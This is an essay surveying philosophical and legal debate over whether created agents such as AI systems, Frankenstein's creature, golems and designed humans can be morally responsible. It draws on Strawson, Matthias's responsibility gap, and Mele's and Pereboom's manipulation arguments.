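# Synthetic humans in fiction and philosophy, and whether created agents can be held responsible

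## What it means to hold a made being responsible

A created agent is any being that someone made on purpose and that pursues goals. Examples include an android in a novel, a computer program that books flights, and a hypothetical person whose designer settled her character before she was born. Since at least Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), writers have asked whether such a being can be responsible for the wrong it does, or whether its maker is responsible for everything it does. Philosophers took up the question because it is hard to answer with the ordinary idea of responsibility, which developed among people whom no other person had designed. Engineers and judges took it up later, once companies were selling machines that learn and act with little supervision.

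An invented case shows the difficulty of holding a made being responsible. The secretary of a tennis club asks a writing program for a comic poem in honour of the retiring treasurer. The program writes one couplet in which the treasurer empties the junior players' fund, which he never did. The secretary, in a hurry, prints the poem in the newsletter without reading to the end, and half the town now thinks the treasurer is a thief. Somebody presumably owes him something. But the secretary asked only for a joke, and the company that built the program has never heard of the treasurer. The program composed the line, but it is hard to say what it would mean to be angry with a program.

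### Cause, blame and law

All three helped cause the harm, but that does little to settle whether they are responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion but may be blameless. Young children also cause damage, though no one could sensibly blame them for it. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre at DePauw University, makes the same distinction for machines. It says that an AI system certainly causes its outputs, but that it is an open question whether the system has the abilities that would make it a fitting target of blame.

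Legal responsibility is different because people make its rules and can change them. Many writers hold that an AI system cannot be legally responsible because it lacks something such as consciousness or free will. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, answers that law is a social construct, so legislators can treat an entity as a legal agent whatever its inner nature. Whether they should is a separate question. Waltermann also describes a gap in existing law. If a software agent breaks a contract in Germany and its operator can show that she violated no obligation herself, nobody is liable and the other party bears the loss. A court could make the tennis club or the software company pay the treasurer without deciding that anyone there had done anything wrong.

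### Three senses of moral responsibility

Moral responsibility may be more than one thing. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes three conceptions of it. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses the agent's own character or values. The agent is answerable for the act when others can fittingly ask for the agent's reasons and the agent can give them. The agent is accountable for the act when resentment, sanctions or demands for repair are a fitting response.

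In his review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) explains that Shoemaker later matched each sense of responsibility with its own emotions. Admiration and disdain respond to character, approval and disapproval to judgment, and gratitude and anger to the regard one person shows another. Shoemaker keeps them apart because some people seem to be fitting targets of one response but not the others. A psychopath's cruelty is really his, so disdain fits. But he has a serious deficit in seeing other people's interests as reasons, so it is pointless to ask why he did not weigh them, and he cannot grasp what an angry person is demanding of him. An adult with a mild intellectual disability may be the reverse case. She may be poor at moral judgment, which would make criticism of her reasoning unfair, but quite able to feel what she has done to someone. Shoemaker thinks anger can also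 fit when people slight others on a whim that reveals nothing about their own character.

Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects this division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On this view, being responsible for something means being open in principle to a demand to justify it. Nobody is responsible for being short, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, not for a justification. Smith treats accountability as answerability in cases where someone has broken a moral obligation to others.

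This dispute matters for created agents. If Shoemaker is right, a machine might be responsible in one thin sense and no other, and "Is it responsible?" may have no single answer. If Smith is right, there is only one test. The explanation for why the couplet calls him a thief lies somewhere in the program's training data and the wording of the request. On Smith's account, whether the program is responsible depends entirely on whether it also has a justification of its own, even a bad one.

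### Control, knowledge and resentment

Most theories hold that an agent can be blamed only if it had control over what it did and knew, or was in a position to know, the relevant facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes the knowledge condition as a cognitive property an agent must have to be responsible for an act. The tennis club's secretary did not know what was in the poem, but she could have read it, so her ignorance is a poor defence.

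Control is harder to define. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most influential of its type, deny that it requires the power to do otherwise. They rely on a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides on an action for his own reasons, unaware that Black would have interfered with his thinking if he had wavered. Jones could not have done anything else, yet he seems responsible because Black never interfered. Fischer and Ravizza require instead that the process leading to the act be the agent's own and responsive to reasons. The responsiveness must form an intelligible pattern. Someone who would refuse to buy a basketball ticket at a thousand dollars but would buy it at two thousand does not grasp how reasons fit together. The pattern must also include responsiveness to some moral reasons.

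A writing program that drops a couplet when told it is false appears from the outside to respond to reasons, but that may not be enough to make it responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* grants, for the sake of argument, that machines could have the relevant control and knowledge, and still finds that they do not seem to qualify as moral agents, beings that can do right or wrong and can fittingly be praised or blamed for it.

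P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" offers one account of what is missing. Strawson started from what blame is like between people. If a stranger treads on your hand by accident, it hurts as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt arouses real resentment. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and indignation reactive attitudes. They respond to the quality of another person's will, meaning the goodwill, malice or indifference behind an act, and they carry a demand for proper regard.

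On this view, an agent can escape blame in two ways, which philosophers now call excuses and exemptions, following Gary Watson. An excuse shows that the agent did not disregard anyone ("I had no idea it was loaded") and leaves the agent's standing intact. An exemption shows that the demand for regard does not make sense for this agent, at least for a time. Strawson's examples include children and people with severe mental disorders. Others take an objective attitude toward them, treating them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The secretary would look for an excuse, but the program could escape blame only through an exemption.

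On one common reading of Strawson's theory, to be responsible is just to be treated as responsible within the practice of blaming. This has the awkward consequence that machines might become responsible if people came to resent them sincerely and in large numbers. R. Jay Wallace agrees that responsibility depends on practices, but he ties those practices to fairness, which leaves them open to criticism. Resenting a thing that could not have understood what was demanded of it would then be unfair, or at least misplaced, however common such resentment became.

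Philosophers also disagree about whether blame needs a listener. Shoemaker thinks the purpose of the anger involved in blame is to make the wrongdoer acknowledge what he has done. Talbert objects that people are also angry with the dead and with hardened Mafiosi they do not expect to reach. The objection is a good one against Shoemaker, but it helps the case for blaming machines only a little, because the anger Talbert defends is still a response to cruelty by an intelligent being.

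Whether a machine can be held responsible is a separate question from whether anyone can wrong it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a being with moral standing has interests that others must take into account for its own sake. A human infant is the clearest case of a moral patient that is not a moral agent. She does no wrong when she pulls a lamp down on her brother, but anyone who neglects her wrongs her. So a created agent might deserve protection long before it deserved blame, and proving that it can never be guilty would not settle what its makers owe it.

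### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) argues that if a machine is exempt from responsibility, sometimes no human can fairly be held responsible for it either. Responsibility ordinarily depends on control. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. A manufacturer transfers control to the user through an instruction manual that states what the device will do.

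This arrangement fails when a machine learns in use. Matthias imagined an advanced version of the robot dog that Sony had been selling since 1999, one able to improve its own gait. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops through the apartment, and injures a small child. The parents had only turned on a toy, and the programmers had written a sound learning procedure that did not specify galloping.

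Matthias traced the change through the history of programming. A traditional programmer writes and can inspect every instruction, so she is responsible for any error. A neural network's knowledge is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so the trainer has to test the system to find out what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while it works, so it has to make mistakes in order to function. The programmer changes from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms". Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a class of harms for which nobody can be held responsible in the usual ways.

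He attributed the dog's errors to the machine itself and called such machines autonomous, though he did not conclude that the dog was guilty. The word "autonomous" can easily suggest a culprit, but in engineering it means independent of people. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, distinguishes independence from direct human intervention, from continuous oversight and from explicit instruction. A lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower has a fair amount of all three. Moral autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by reasons that one can recognise and assess, which a machine does not gain merely by lacking supervision. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that an AI system would need far more moral autonomy than people then attributed to such systems to explain its own reasoning in the full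 sense.

Matthias's argument is probably weakest on prediction. Makers of a learning machine cannot foresee the particular accident, but they often know that accidents of that general type will happen. Matthias set this aside because statistics about how well most lifts perform cannot guarantee against error. Yet people blame a driver who hits a cyclist after two nights without sleep, even though she could not have foreseen that particular collision. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling a learning lift without proper warnings.

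Porter grants that people sometimes lack control and knowledge at the moment of harm, but denies that this leaves a gap, because responsibility traces back to the decision to delegate the task. That decision belongs both to the people who designed and approved the system and to the person who put it to work. They are blameworthy if they were negligent or if the purpose did not morally justify the risk. This view gives a sensible result in the tennis club's case, since the company chose to sell a program that could write about real people and the secretary chose to let it write about this one. Part of Matthias's gap remains, because careful people with a good purpose may still cause a terrible harm that is attributable to them and for which nobody deserves blame. But that resembles an ordinary accident, and societies have long spread the cost of accidents through insurance and taxes.

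Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, by contrast, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they matter much. Others had warned that the gaps would make lawful war impossible or erode public trust in the courts. Gogoshin replies that the practice of blaming was already flawed and often harmful, and that its real benefits, chiefly encouraging responsible behaviour, do not depend on finding someone who deserves to suffer. Whether readers are persuaded depends almost entirely on what they already think about blame. Anyone who thinks that the treasurer is entitled to resent somebody, and that the resentment has value apart from its effects, will still think something is missing.

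### Poems and legal arguments

Most of the machines in this debate carry, lift or drive things, which nobody takes as self-expression, but readers usually take a poem to come from an inner life. A poem about grief by something that has never lost anything can therefore strike them as a kind of forgery. Anyone who credits a machine with a poem, or hears malice in the treasurer's couplet, is already treating the words as attributable to somebody.

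A legal argument is a test of answerability, much as a poem is a test of attributability. Its merit does not depend on what its author felt, and a machine can set out its premises as well as anyone. But a court will act on its reasons, so the judge needs someone who can vouch that the cited cases exist and explain why one precedent governs and another does not.

One question is whether being made is itself an excuse. Some philosophers argue that an agent whose maker planned its later choices cannot be responsible for them, although humans do not choose the character they start with either. It is also unsettled whether ill will requires consciousness or only a settled pattern of acting against other people's interests. An agent that gives reasons on request may be answering for itself, or it may only be producing the text that an answer would contain. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that the responsible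 party is the one whose motives punishment and reward can alter, a standard that a reinforcement-learning program comes close to meeting. Schemes such as Argentina's proposed non-human corporation give the question of sanctions some urgency, because it is unclear whether a court could impose any loss that would matter to a machine.

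## Frankenstein's creature and the share of blame that falls on the maker

Mary Shelley's novel contains the best-known plea by a created agent in fiction in its own defence. Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, assembles a being eight feet tall, brings him to life, finds him hideous and runs out of the room. Victor never names him, so readers usually call him the creature. Within a few years the creature has strangled Victor's young brother, his closest friend and his bride, and has let a servant be executed for the brother's murder. He denies none of this but argues about who is to blame, once to Victor in the middle of the book and once over Victor's dead body at the end.

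The title page of the 1818 edition of Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* carries three lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which Adam asks God, "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" Shelley dropped the lines from the 1831 edition and also softened the case against Victor. According to modern annotations of the text, his own hubris is to blame for how things turn out in the 1818 version, while in 1831 he is at the mercy of fate or chance, so the complaint against the maker is stronger in the earlier version.

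### The creature's plea

The first speech takes place on a glacier in the Alps, after Victor's brother William and the servant, Justine Moritz, are both dead. Victor wants to kill the creature on sight. The creature asks for a hearing first, arguing that human laws, bloody as they are, let the guilty speak before sentence. He adds that Victor calls him a murderer and yet would destroy his own creature with an easy conscience. The creature's procedural point is hard to answer, though Justine had spoken at her trial and the judges still condemned her for his crime.

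The creature then says what Victor owes him. "I am thy creature," he pleads, and "I ought to be thy Adam". He offers to be mild and docile if Victor does his part. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) begin their argument about what makers owe their creations with this passage.

Most of the creature's own account is evidence that he began life benevolent and that misery made him vicious. He hides in a shed beside the cottage of a poor family, the De Laceys, and steals their food until he realises they are going hungry. He then lives on berries and nuts and gathers firewood for them at night. He learns to speak by watching them through a crack in the wall. When he finally introduces himself to the father, who is blind, the old man treats him kindly, but the son, Felix, comes home and beats him with a stick. The creature could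 tear Felix apart but holds back. Later he saves a girl from drowning in a river, and the man with her shoots him.

He then meets William and seizes him, hoping to bring him up as a friend, since a child might be too young for prejudice. William shouts that his father is a Frankenstein, and the creature strangles him and exults at discovering that he can make his maker suffer. He takes a portrait William was carrying and hides it in the dress of Justine, who is asleep nearby. He learned enough about human law from lessons he overheard at the cottage to expect that she will be executed.

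After telling his story, the creature asks Victor to make him a female companion as ugly as himself, and promises that the two of them will go to the wilds of South America and trouble nobody. He says his vices come from solitude and will disappear when it ends. He also threatens Victor with more misery if he refuses. Victor agrees, but later tears the half-finished female to pieces, partly because she would be a thinking being and might refuse to honour a bargain others had made before she existed. The creature seems to have overlooked this, although he complains of being made without his own consent. Because Victor destroys her, nobody finds out whether happiness would have made the creature good again. The creature kills Victor's friend Henry Clerval, and then Victor's bride, Elizabeth, on her wedding night.

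The creature makes his last speech to Robert Walton, an explorer who had taken the dying Victor aboard his ship in the Arctic. He calls himself a wretch, recalls the innocent people he has strangled, and says that Walton cannot hate him as much as he hates himself. He means to burn himself to death. But he also asks why he should count as the only criminal when all mankind had sinned against him, and why nobody hates Felix or the man who shot him. Walton, whom Victor had warned about the creature's eloquence, thinks he is a hypocrite who regrets only that his victim is now out of reach. But the creature's earlier speech reaches Walton only through Victor, who had good reason to leave out anything that favoured the creature, so the parts that do favour him are probably reliable.

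### Two conclusions from one story

Without its eloquence, the plea runs roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who makes a being that can suffer owes it care.
2. Victor made the creature and abandoned him.
3. The creature was benevolent at first, but Victor's neglect and other people's cruelty made him miserable, and misery made him vicious.
4. His viciousness led him to kill.
5. A person who breaks a duty, and so helps to bring about a killing, shares the blame for it.
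6. Therefore Victor shares the blame for the killings.
7. Nobody deserves blame for an act that springs from a viciousness which other people's wrongs produced.
8. Therefore the creature does not deserve blame for the killings.

Victor's guilt is no evidence that the creature is innocent. Suppose a father trains his son to pick pockets. If the son is seven when he takes his first wallet, most people would blame only the father. If he is forty, has understood for decades what theft does to its victims, and takes another, they would blame the son as well. The father's wrong is the same in both cases, so whether the son is to blame depends on something about the son, such as what he understands and can control.

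Blame has no fixed total, and two people can each be fully to blame for the same death. This is easy to get wrong because compensation does have a fixed total. When a court orders two defendants to pay for one broken window, whatever the first pays reduces what the second owes.

So the creature is innocent only if nobody deserves blame for viciousness that others' wrongs produced. But Felix had also lost his fortune and his country after helping a man who then betrayed him, which helps explain why he was ready to see a stranger as a threat. If ill treatment excuses strangling a child, it surely excuses Felix for beating the creature with a stick, and the creature has to stop accusing him.

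In his last speech the creature mostly gives up the rule. He says that he is guilty and that others are too, which is consistent and probably correct. He still offers Walton one excuse, that he was the slave of an impulse he detested and could not disobey, but his actions contradict it. He spared Felix in a rage, offered Victor terms, and kept to them while he thought Victor was keeping his. After Victor broke them, he named the wedding night as the time of his revenge and waited for it. Fischer and Ravizza judge control by whether an agent responds to reasons in an intelligible pattern, and by that test he had a good deal of it.

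### Robert Harris and the murderer's childhood

Many readers will still feel that the creature's history matters. Philosophers have examined that feeling most closely through a real murderer, Robert Alton Harris, whom Gary Watson discussed in his 1987 essay "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil". Agule retells the case from newspapers and court opinions in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*. In 1978 Harris and his brother kidnapped two teenagers, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, near San Diego because they wanted a car for a bank robbery. Harris promised the boys they would not be harmed, then shot them both. Afterwards he laughed about it and ate a hamburger the boys had bought for lunch.

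Robert Harris was born months early after his father attacked his pregnant mother. His father beat him with a bamboo cane, and would load a gun, threaten to shoot him and tell him to run. When Harris was fourteen, his mother abandoned him and took his siblings with her. He spent most of his early teens in youth facilities and prisons, where he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself. Pete Wilson, the governor of California who refused him clemency, spoke of his great compassion for "Robert Harris the child".

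Watson described his reaction to Harris as ambivalence. Learning about Harris's childhood changed his blame but did not end it. According to the philosopher Richard Holton's lecture notes, *Free Will XI*, Watson's thought was "No wonder!" and not "It had to be!". Harris's past helps explain his cruelty without making it look compelled, and people still see him as both a victim and a perpetrator.

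This reaction is awkward for Watson's theory. Michael Smith, in *Gary Watson*, quotes Watson's view that "the boundaries of moral responsibility are the boundaries of intelligible moral address". On this view, blaming someone means making a moral demand of him, so it makes sense only if he can understand the demand. Holton objects that whether anyone can get through to Harris depends on what Harris is like now, and how he became that way seems irrelevant. Robert H. Wallace describes a more disturbing difficulty that Watson also saw in Strawson's account. If only members of the moral community are responsible, someone evil enough to have left it altogether is exempt.

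The creature comes close to being such a case. He tells Walton that evil became his good once Elizabeth was dead. If he had really been beyond the reach of moral demands from then on, he would not be to blame for luring Victor north into the Arctic until the chase killed him. But he understands every demand that anyone makes of him, and in the end he makes the same demands of himself more harshly than Walton does. By Watson's standard he is a moral agent, and more clearly so than Harris.

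Philosophers have several explanations of why a terrible past seems to matter. One is that it matters only through the damage it leaves. Agule reports that doctors later offered evidence that Harris had organic brain damage, childhood head injuries and post-traumatic stress disorder. The creature shows no comparable damage and reasons better than his maker.

Fischer and Ravizza add a history condition, which requires that the agent's outlook arose in the right way. The agent must have come to see himself as someone whose choices have effects and whom others may fairly judge. Children usually acquire this view of themselves because adults praise and blame them. Harris plausibly never had the chance. The creature had no parents and learned about people only by watching a family through a crack in a wall and reading a few books, yet in his last speech he talks like someone who sees himself in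 exactly this way.

Derk Pereboom offers the most radical explanation. If Harris's childhood was the ultimate source of his crimes, then outside forces are the ultimate source of everyone's acts, and nobody deserves blame. This would clear the creature, but it would also clear Victor, and so defeat the stronger half of the creature's plea, that Victor is to blame. Shelley's 1831 revisions bring the novel closer to this view by making Victor a victim of fate.

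Agule himself thinks these theories are wrong about where the difficulty lies. Each should give a single verdict on how responsible Harris was, and that verdict should end the discomfort, but it does not. He argues that blame and sympathy can both be fitting responses to Harris, even though they dispose people to treat him in incompatible ways. It therefore remains hard to decide whether and how to blame him.

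How well the creature can answer blame depends partly on who is blaming him. His history gives him a strong answer to Victor, who helped to make him what he is. There is something shameless about Victor's denouncing him as a devil without examining his own conduct. The same history gives the creature no answer to Justine, who did him no injury and could have condemned him without embarrassment.

### What a maker owes

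The case against Victor needs the first premise of the plea, that a maker owes care to what he makes. Schwitzgebel and Garza defend a version of it for artificial beings with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. They argue separately that such beings could have the same moral standing as people, but they also claim that people would owe these beings more than they owe human strangers. Unlike someone who passes a stranger in the street, a maker decides that the being will exist and usually has some choice about what it will be like, so the maker takes on responsibility for how its life goes.

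They compare a maker's duties to those of an employer, a parent and a god. An employer's duties to an employee are probably too weak. A parent's duties come closest when the new being could not survive alone and its maker shapes it as it grows, though the comparison weakens if it has mature judgment from the start. A god's duties to its creatures may be the best model when the maker has profound control, such as the power to adjust the personalities of conscious beings in a simulated world at will. Frankenstein's creature fits the parental model fairly well because, despite his giant body, he could not at first tell one of his senses from another.

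Makers would also have to choose features that do not doom the being to pointless misery. Victor failed badly at this. He made the creature enormous because small parts were slowing his work, and people who saw it fled or attacked. At the cottage, the only person who gave it a fair hearing was a blind man. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend designing such beings so that ordinary people's emotional reactions match the beings' real moral standing, since an ugly machine may attract less concern than it deserves.

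A writer in MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) argues that parents' special concern for their children is "messy, hormonal, and very much organic" and existed long before philosophy, so it is not a principle that anyone could extend to machines. This is plausible as psychology, but people hold parents to their duties whether or not they feel that concern. A father who feels nothing for his newborn still may not leave her in a forest. If the duty came only from instinct, Victor, who lacks it, would have done nothing wrong by running away. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend makers' obligations to simpler artificial life and suggest that these may resemble an owner's obligations to a pet.

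A more serious objection is that existence is a gift, and that whoever receives it has no right to complain about the terms. Schwitzgebel and Garza give the example of a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the owner calls it ungrateful. He says that it owes him its life, that he would never have built it had he known he must pay forever, and that its two years were good ones. People sometimes defend humane farming in the same way, arguing that the steer would not have existed if the rancher had not planned to slaughter it, and that it had a pleasant life on the hills before it was killed.

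Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with a story about a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a son and raise him happily for eight years. On his ninth birthday they decide they would rather buy a boat. Nobody else can easily take him, so they kill him painlessly. They explain that they would not have had him if they had known they must support him until he was eighteen. This defence is monstrous, but it has the same form as the robot owner's. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that a child may in some sense owe his existence to his parents, but that this does not entitle them to end it. They are less sure what to say about the steer.

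The reply works because it shows that a maker cannot create a binding condition just by having it in mind. Victor relied on much the same thought when he doubted that the female would honour a bargain made before she existed. Insisting that the boy has a claim because he is human would change the subject from gifts to the moral standing of machines. Besides, the objection covers only lives that are worth living on the whole. By the time the creature reached the glacier, his life had contained little except loneliness and injury, though he told Victor that it was still dear to him.

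Even so, neglecting someone is different from sharing the blame for the murders he commits. The plea's fifth premise is too broad, because a breach of duty can help to cause a death that nobody could have expected. What Victor could foresee changed during the story. On the night he fled, he had no particular reason to expect killings, although a sensible person would have worried about leaving a confused giant alone near a town. When he came back and found the creature gone, he was delighted and made no effort to find him. After William's death he was certain that the creature had killed him, but he let the court try Justine without mentioning the creature because he thought people would take him for a madman. He therefore bears much more of the blame for her death than for William's.

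Before he dies, Victor admits that he had a duty to make the creature as happy as he could, but says that his greater duty to humanity justified his refusal to make it a companion. He may be right, since the companion might have been dangerous. But this defence doesn't excuse him for leaving the room on the first night, because staying would have been better for both humanity and the creature.

### The golem and the maker's whole responsibility

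Blame is easier to assign in older tales about artificial servants. The golem of Jewish legend is a clay man brought to life by a holy name. In the best-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes one to serve and protect his community. It carries out orders, but runs wild when the rabbi forgets to remove the name before the Sabbath. The people of Prague fetch the rabbi instead of arguing with the golem or resenting it.

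*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026, is a modern statement of this attitude. It compares early automata and computers with the golem, with Talos, the bronze giant who guarded Crete, and with the statue that came to life for the sculptor Pygmalion. It argues that all these artificial agents have limited autonomy, authority delegated by humans, some means of override, and a need for human oversight. On this view, when something goes wrong, the failure lies in human design and governance, even where the system is opaque or hard to control, so moral responsibility rests "unambiguously" with human actors and institutions.

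This verdict on the golem is right mainly because the golem in these stories cannot give reasons or understand a reproach, so blaming it would be pointless. The fact that somebody made it matters little. A much older story in the Talmud describes a similar being. A rabbi creates a man and sends him to a colleague, who speaks to him, gets no answer, concludes that he is artificial and tells him to return to his dust. Frankenstein's creature, by contrast, gives reasons and understands reproaches for several chapters. He also differs from the delegated servant, since Victor gave him no task, kept no means of stopping him and did not supervise him for a single day.

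*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* is more convincing when it warns that people will use machines to escape their own responsibility. Victor does something like this on his deathbed, when he finds nothing to blame in his past conduct but urges Walton to destroy the creature. But preventing this doesn't require putting all the responsibility on makers, because blaming the creature takes no blame off Victor. Victor also never wanted any of the creature's victims dead. A maker who planned the murders and built the creature to commit them would be guiltier than Victor, and some philosophers argue that the creature would then bear no responsibility.

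## Ernie, Plum and the argument that a designed agent cannot be responsible

Diana is a goddess who wants a particular event to happen in thirty years' time. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at any one moment and the laws of nature together allow only one future, and she knows both the state and the laws. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in the womb of a woman named Mary. She has worked out that it will grow into Ernie, a man with ideal self-control who, thirty years later, will think carefully about what to do, judge that a certain act is best, and do it, bringing about the event. After creating the zygote, Diana never interferes with him again.

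The philosopher Alfred Mele published this story in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). It is a design case, a thought experiment in which someone creates an agent so that it will later perform a chosen act. Mele leaves the act open, so suppose Ernie empties a charity's bank account. Frankenstein's creature could blame his maker only for neglect, but Ernie's maker chose the theft before Ernie had a brain. Many people who hear the story conclude that Ernie is not to blame. If they are right, the same may be true of every machine that an engineer builds for a purpose.

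### Mele's argument and Pereboom's four cases

Mele's zygote argument is short.

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible.
2. In a deterministic universe, the origin of an ordinary human zygote does not differ from the origin of Ernie's in any way that matters to freedom or responsibility.
3. Therefore nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

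The first premise rests on a reaction to the story, that Ernie looks like Diana's instrument. The second rests on a comparison between Ernie and ordinary people. Like everyone else, Ernie did not choose his zygote, and in a deterministic universe conditions long before a person's birth settle everything that person will do. If wind and chemistry had happened to put the same atoms together, Ernie would have reasoned and stolen in the same way.

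The argument is aimed at compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Mele takes no side on whether they are right. But he thinks compatibilists should keep the second premise and give up the first, and so accept that Ernie is responsible for the theft.

The philosopher Patrick Todd points out that the story supports less than the first premise. Diana cared about one act, so at most she took away Ernie's responsibility for that act and for the value behind it. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, uses a stronger version that Mele also suggested, in which Diana wants and arranges everything Ernie ever does. This makes Ernie look more like a puppet, but less like anything an engineer could build. A company that makes a delivery robot wants the parcels to arrive, but has no view about most of the turns the robot will take.

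Derk Pereboom had used a longer argument to reach a similar conclusion in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, and can respond to reasons against killing, so he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have set for responsibility.

In Case 1, neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly, by something like radio, and produce the reasoning that leads him to kill. In Case 2, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, knowing where this would lead, and then left him alone. In Case 3, his family and community, rather than neuroscientists, trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In Case 4, he is an ordinary man with an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe.

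Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and challenges them to find a difference between any case and the next that would make him responsible. He says it seems irrelevant whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the killing. If there is no such difference, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom concludes that the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

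Michael McKenna recommends running the argument in reverse, starting from the ordinary Plum of Case 4. If that Plum may well be responsible, and none of the steps between cases makes a difference, he may well be responsible in every case, even when neuroscientists are manipulating him. John Martin Fischer draws a line between the first two cases instead. The process that produces Plum's choice is not his own when neuroscientists steer him directly, but it is when they only settle what he is like at the start, because nobody has replaced his way of reasoning with another. This seems the most natural place to draw the line, although it means blaming Plum for a killing that scientists planned before he could talk.

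### Robots as manipulated people

Mele and Pereboom used designed people to ask about human responsibility in general. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, by the Helsinki philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, applies cases of manipulated people to robots. They argue, roughly, that a person whose values someone else installed is not autonomous, because she does not govern herself by goals that are authentically hers, so nobody can fairly hold her responsible for acting on them. Since engineers install a robot's character in much the same way, they conclude that a robot cannot be responsible, even if it has every capacity that moral agency requires.

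The last clause makes the argument important. Someone who exempts machines from responsibility because they understand too little may have to reconsider when the machines understand more. On Hakli and Mäkelä's view, no improvement would help, because nothing a robot learns can change where it came from. They also argue that a robot cannot share responsibility as a member of a team with people, because something that cannot be a moral agent cannot be even partly responsible.

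Those who argue that a designed robot cannot be responsible cannot simply borrow Mele's argument. They need his first premise, that Ernie is not responsible, but they also need his second premise, that Ernie does not differ significantly from an ordinary person, to be false. If it is true, whatever excuses the robot also excuses the engineers who built it. In a survey of the debate, Behdadi and Munthe give this as an objection to any rule that excludes machines because they have a designer. Such a rule will fail to separate machines from human beings, who are supposed to be the clearest examples of moral agents.

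Hakli and Mäkelä reply that an agent can be autonomous in a deterministic universe as long as its choices come from its own authentic goals and values. Gudmunsen objects that this does not answer Frankfurt and Fischer, who also believe that responsibility is compatible with determinism and who think that Ernie's goals are as authentic as anyone's. So Hakli and Mäkelä still have to describe a kind of history that ordinary people have and Ernie lacks.

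Mele developed the account of autonomy they rely on in an earlier book, using a different kind of victim. Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work. Her colleague Beth enjoys a more varied life and does less philosophy. After failing to persuade Beth to change, their dean has scientists secretly give her Ann's values. Beth is surprised to find that she now loves working hard, and she approves of the change. The two women are now psychological twins, yet Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, the difference can lie only in how each came to be the way she is.

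The scientists injured Beth by bypassing her mind, which already had values and could revise them. A new robot has no such mind for its engineers to bypass, so it is more like Ernie, whom Mele says compatibilists should hold responsible. A closer parallel to Beth would be a robot that had worked for ten years and formed its own habits before its owner overwrote them overnight. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is stronger for that robot than for a new one.

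Corporations are a further difficulty for the argument, because people design them too, and most people think a company can be to blame for poisoning a river. In 2023 Simon Courtenage offered a version on which corporations can be responsible but machines cannot. He says a responsible agent must control its act, intend it, and know what harm will follow. A company can meet these conditions through its policies, plans and voting rules. A machine seems at first to meet them too, through its programs and memory.

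Courtenage thinks that the machine lacks the control needed for responsibility. If X secretly limits what Y can do, so that all his options will hurt Z, Y may still be responsible for the one he takes, since he may really want to take it. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of sparing Z, Courtenage argues, Y is not responsible. Design affects a machine in this second way, because its makers want some assurance that it will achieve their goal, and so they decide what it will want as well as what it can do.

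A company's founders try to do the same with its charter. But a company is made up partly of people the charter did not create, and its directors can bring in their own convictions about the environment and rewrite the articles. A machine has users and supervisors, but none of its parts are people. Courtenage applies this to Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara must decide whether to give up some of the fluid she runs on to destroy a machine that she believes is making a girl ill. Courtenage says that either choice would come directly or indirectly from her design, so she would not be responsible for it.

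A machine might also rewrite its own goals, much as directors rewrite a charter. Courtenage replies that it would judge those goals by standards from the original design, and so would never escape that design. But a woman who gives up her parents' religion at thirty also judges it by standards she first learned from other people, and nobody concludes that she was never free to leave. Courtenage is more convincing about randomness. Picking between two acts by chance does not make a machine intend either one, and its designers decided that it should pick that way.

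He concedes that a loose enough design might leave room for responsibility. His example is a robot that has only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and must find out from them how to do it. He does not say how loose the design must be. This may be a large concession, since makers often value a machine because they do not have to tell it how to do its job.

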